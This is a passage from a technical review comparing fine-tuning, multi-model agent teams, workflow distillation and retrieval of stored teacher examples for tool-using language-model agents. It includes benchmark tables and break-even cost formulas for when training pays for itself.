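Ordinary fine-tuning did only about as well as the better workflows. The percentages imply about 153 tasks, so AgentFold's lead over fine-tuned ReAct is one task on the smaller model and four or five on the larger one. This is a weak result for fine-tuning, because the training tasks came from the corresponding tool environments, so the tools should have been familiar.

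Fine-tuning on HyperTool trajectories did much better, and the 32B model almost matched its teacher, which scored 36.60%. Du and colleagues didn't test an untrained model with HyperTool, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the training. Results for CodeAct, the nearest untrained equivalent, suggest that both matter. The advantage over CodeAct varied by task. In financial analysis with the 8B model, fine-tuned HyperTool solved 62.5% of tasks and CodeAct solved 20%, but in web search CodeAct led by 22% to 18%. A web page often changes what an agent should do next, so a program written in advance is less useful for web search.

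How fine-tuning compared with the workflows depended on the quality of the training data. Removing the filter that excluded trajectories with broken code or failed calls lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 33.33% to 18.06%, below three of the four untrained workflows. Removing the filter that checked answers against the tools' results lowered it to 21.05%.

Rewriting tool descriptions helped Qwen3-4B more than fine-tuning did on another team's dataset. It also works with models whose weights only their developers can change. Guo, Dong and colleagues used it to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on BFCL v2 by up to 1.4 points.

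### Teams of fine-tuned models

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, gave each member of an agent team its own fine-tuned weights. Their system, α-UMi, has a planner, a caller and a summariser:

rₜ ~ π(· | hₜ; θ_plan), then aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, rₜ; θ_call)

The planner, caller and summariser each have their own weights. The planner reads the history and writes a reason for the next step. It can then hand over to the caller, which writes the tool call, hand over to the summariser, which writes the final answer, or end the attempt.

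The order of training was crucial. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned one LLaMA-2 model on complete ToolBench trajectories, then made three copies and trained each copy further on a different part of those trajectories. The table shows how often each arrangement chose the same tool as a reference solution.

| Arrangement | 7B, familiar tools | 7B, new tools | 13B, familiar tools | 13B, new tools |
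|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on the whole task | 53.26 | 56.54 | 59.67 | 60.04 |
| One model, trained to play all three roles | 51.83 | 56.89 | 58.96 | 62.78 |
| Three models, each trained on its role only | 45.11 | 53.40 | 50.54 | 56.71 |
| Three models, trained on the whole task, then on their roles | 58.94 | 60.47 | 63.03 | 64.21 |

The full method beat the single model by 3 to 6 points on both new and familiar tools. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a third pass over the data hardly reduced the single model's loss. Specialist models not trained on the whole task did worst.

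In the second row, a single set of weights filled all three roles and did worse than separate weights. This result is relevant to the finding that one agent can often fill every role in a team. The gap for the 7B model was 7.1 points on familiar tools and 3.6 on new ones, and for the 13B model it was 4.1 and 1.4. Shen and colleagues argue that a small model lacks the capacity to master three roles at once, and the smaller gap at 13B fits that explanation. If they are right, a much larger model may gain little from separate weights.

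α-UMi also works with DFSDT, which makes it a combination of role division, fine-tuning and search. In that form the 7B version passed 70.9% of ToolBench requests under the original, lenient scoring. The paper puts its lead over ToolLLaMA at 10.2 points, but that figure rests on a misprinted average for ToolLLaMA, and the real lead is 4.2.

A team of models like this takes about as long to run as a single model, because the models divide the text between them instead of generating more of it. A request took 6.27 seconds, compared with 6.41 for the single 7B model. But training took 63 hours instead of 42 on the same machines, and storage tripled. When the tools change, a developer might retrain only the caller, though Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

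### Putting a workflow into the weights

*Distillation* usually means training a small model on a large model's outputs. A developer can distil a workflow in a similar way. The workflow runs on many training requests, a checker keeps the successful results, and the model learns to produce them without the workflow's extra steps. Those steps are then needed only to create the training data, rather than for every later request.

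In the template study, fine-tuning on template reasoning beat fine-tuning on bare calls in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 2.9 points on BFCL and 2.3 on Nexus. The benefit is clearest for Mistral-7B, which couldn't follow the template as a prompt and scored 46.88 on BFCL, less than with no reasoning at all. After training it scored 71.40. The size of the benefit is less certain for LLaMA, because the paper reports two scores, 69.73 and 62.76, for what appears to be the same model trained on bare calls.

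The choice of workflow to distil also affects performance. Dang and colleagues also made training data with two shorter templates. LLaMA's BFCL score, weighted by the number of questions, was 74.10 with the seven-step template and 71.27 and 70.20 with the shorter ones. For judging relevance, the simplest template was best, at 80.28 compared with 75.61.

ToolLLaMA shows that distillation can miss some of the benefit of search. The model was trained on successful solutions that ChatGPT found with DFSDT, so in a sense it learned from search. Yet on the repaired benchmark it still scored 33.9% when it followed a single path and 46.6% when it could search. This is probably because search provides information the model can't have in advance, such as the error message from an API that has just failed. The template provides only a way of reading the request and the schemas, which a model can learn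 in training. If so, self-checking against a schema should distil well, while a workflow that depends on live results should keep helping after training.

HyperTool uses distillation to train a model to group tool calls as the large model does. The model learns only this grouping, so a program still runs the code block after training.

### Keeping the examples outside the model

A system can also learn from a stronger model's examples without training on them. In Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, a large "teacher", Claude Sonnet 4.5, first completes a few hundred tasks. A program stores its trajectories. A cheaper "student", GPT-4.1-mini, then handles new tasks as follows:

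1. Before each step, the program finds the stored steps most similar to the current situation and puts them in the student's prompt, with the teacher's reasoning.
2. The student proposes three actions.
3. If all three agree, the program executes the action. If they differ, the teacher decides that step.

The next table gives success rates and average cost per task for ALFWorld's household chores and AppWorld's simulated apps. The costs exclude collecting the examples.

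| System | ALFWorld | Cost | AppWorld | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89% | $0.059 | 83% | $0.589 |
| Student alone | 18% | $0.018 | 28% | $0.051 |
| Student with examples | 87% | $0.026 | 55% | $0.089 |
| Student with examples and teacher's help | 96% | $0.024 | 66% | $0.17 |

On ALFWorld, the student outperformed its teacher while relying on it for only 4% of steps. The examples explain this, since the teacher also reached 94% when given its own earlier solutions. The examples lengthened the student's prompts but cut its steps per task from 27 to 12, so it was cheaper to run than the longer prompts would suggest.

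Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the ALFWorld examples, and it scored 94%. With 134 test tasks, that is practically a tie with 96%. On AppWorld, fine-tuning failed. The commercial service couldn't complete the training, and Llama-3.3-70B learned to reproduce the examples but solved no tasks. Other teams have fine-tuned agents for equally long tasks, so these failures are evidence that fine-tuning is easy to get wrong, but they don't show that it can't work on AppWorld.

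Stored examples, like training examples, help only with what they cover. The researchers examined 53 AppWorld tasks on which the teacher succeeded and the student with examples failed. A judge model attributed 33 of the failures to missing examples. In one task, the student had to remove songs from a Spotify queue, but the retrieved examples showed only how to list the queue, not how to delete from it. Harder tasks were affected most. With the teacher's help, the student solved 91% of the easiest AppWorld tasks but only 43% of the hardest, where the teacher alone solved 71%.

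Unlike ordinary SFT, the method can bring in the teacher when the student meets an unfamiliar tool. This happens if the student's three proposals differ, but not if the student makes the same mistake three times. The developer can then add a few examples of the new tool in minutes, or delete those for an old one. None of the experiments changed the tools between the examples and the tests, so how well this works is unknown.

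### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning costs money once and a workflow costs money on every request. Let T be the cost of the training data and the training itself, w the workflow's cost per request and s the fine-tuned model's. After n requests the workflow has cost nw and the fine-tuned model T + ns. The two are equal when

n = T / (w − s)

and beyond that number of requests the fine-tuned model is cheaper. If w is no greater than s, training never pays on cost alone.

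Sarukkai and colleagues use the same formula to calculate when using their stored examples becomes cheaper overall than always using the teacher. On ALFWorld, 500 teacher runs cost $29.50 and each later task saves $0.035, so the method breaks even after 843 tasks. On AppWorld, it breaks even after 207 tasks.

Their data also allow a rough comparison with fine-tuning. Both methods need the teacher's examples, so T includes only what training adds. The workflow costs $0.024 per task. A fine-tuned student wouldn't need examples in its prompt. If it used as much text as the teacher did, about 16,000 tokens read and 700 written, it would cost about $0.008 at GPT-4.1-mini's standard price, although providers may charge more for a fine-tuned model. Suppose that training and an engineer's time come to $400. Then

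n = 400 / (0.024 − 0.008) = 25,000 tasks

Computing time is often the smaller part of T. Each fine-tuning run in the template study took about 15 GPU-hours, which would cost $30 at an assumed $2 per hour, while preparing data, testing and fixing failed runs can take days of paid work. w varies widely. A reviewer can make a request take six times as long, and some teams of agents use several times as much text as a single agent. Training pays for itself much sooner when the workflow it replaces is expensive.

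Now suppose that the tools change after every M requests and that each change requires retraining at a cost of R. This adds R/M to the cost of every request, and the break-even point becomes

n = T / (w − s − R/M)

If retraining costs $100 and the tools change every 10,000 tasks, R/M is $0.01. The saving per task drops from $0.016 to $0.006, and training breaks even after about 67,000 tasks instead of 25,000. If the tools change every 5,000 tasks, R/M is $0.02, which exceeds the $0.016 saving, so training never breaks even. Both the workflow and the fine-tuned model would need new examples after a change, but 100 more teacher runs cost $5.90.

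These formulas assume that both systems are equally accurate. If they aren't, and each wrong result costs d, the break-even point without retraining is

n = T / [(w − s) + d(p_s − p_w)]

where p_s and p_w are the accuracies of the fine-tuned model and the workflow. LLaMA-3.1-8B's scores with the template show how much this term can matter. The prompted and fine-tuned versions write similar reasoning, so w and s are nearly equal. Suppose that a wrong call costs $0.10 and T is again $400. With BFCL's accuracies, 75.28% after fine-tuning and 69.65% with the prompt, training pays for itself after about 71,000 requests. With those from Nexus, 30.23% and 33.09%, the fine-tuned model makes more mistakes than the prompted one, and each further request adds to the loss.
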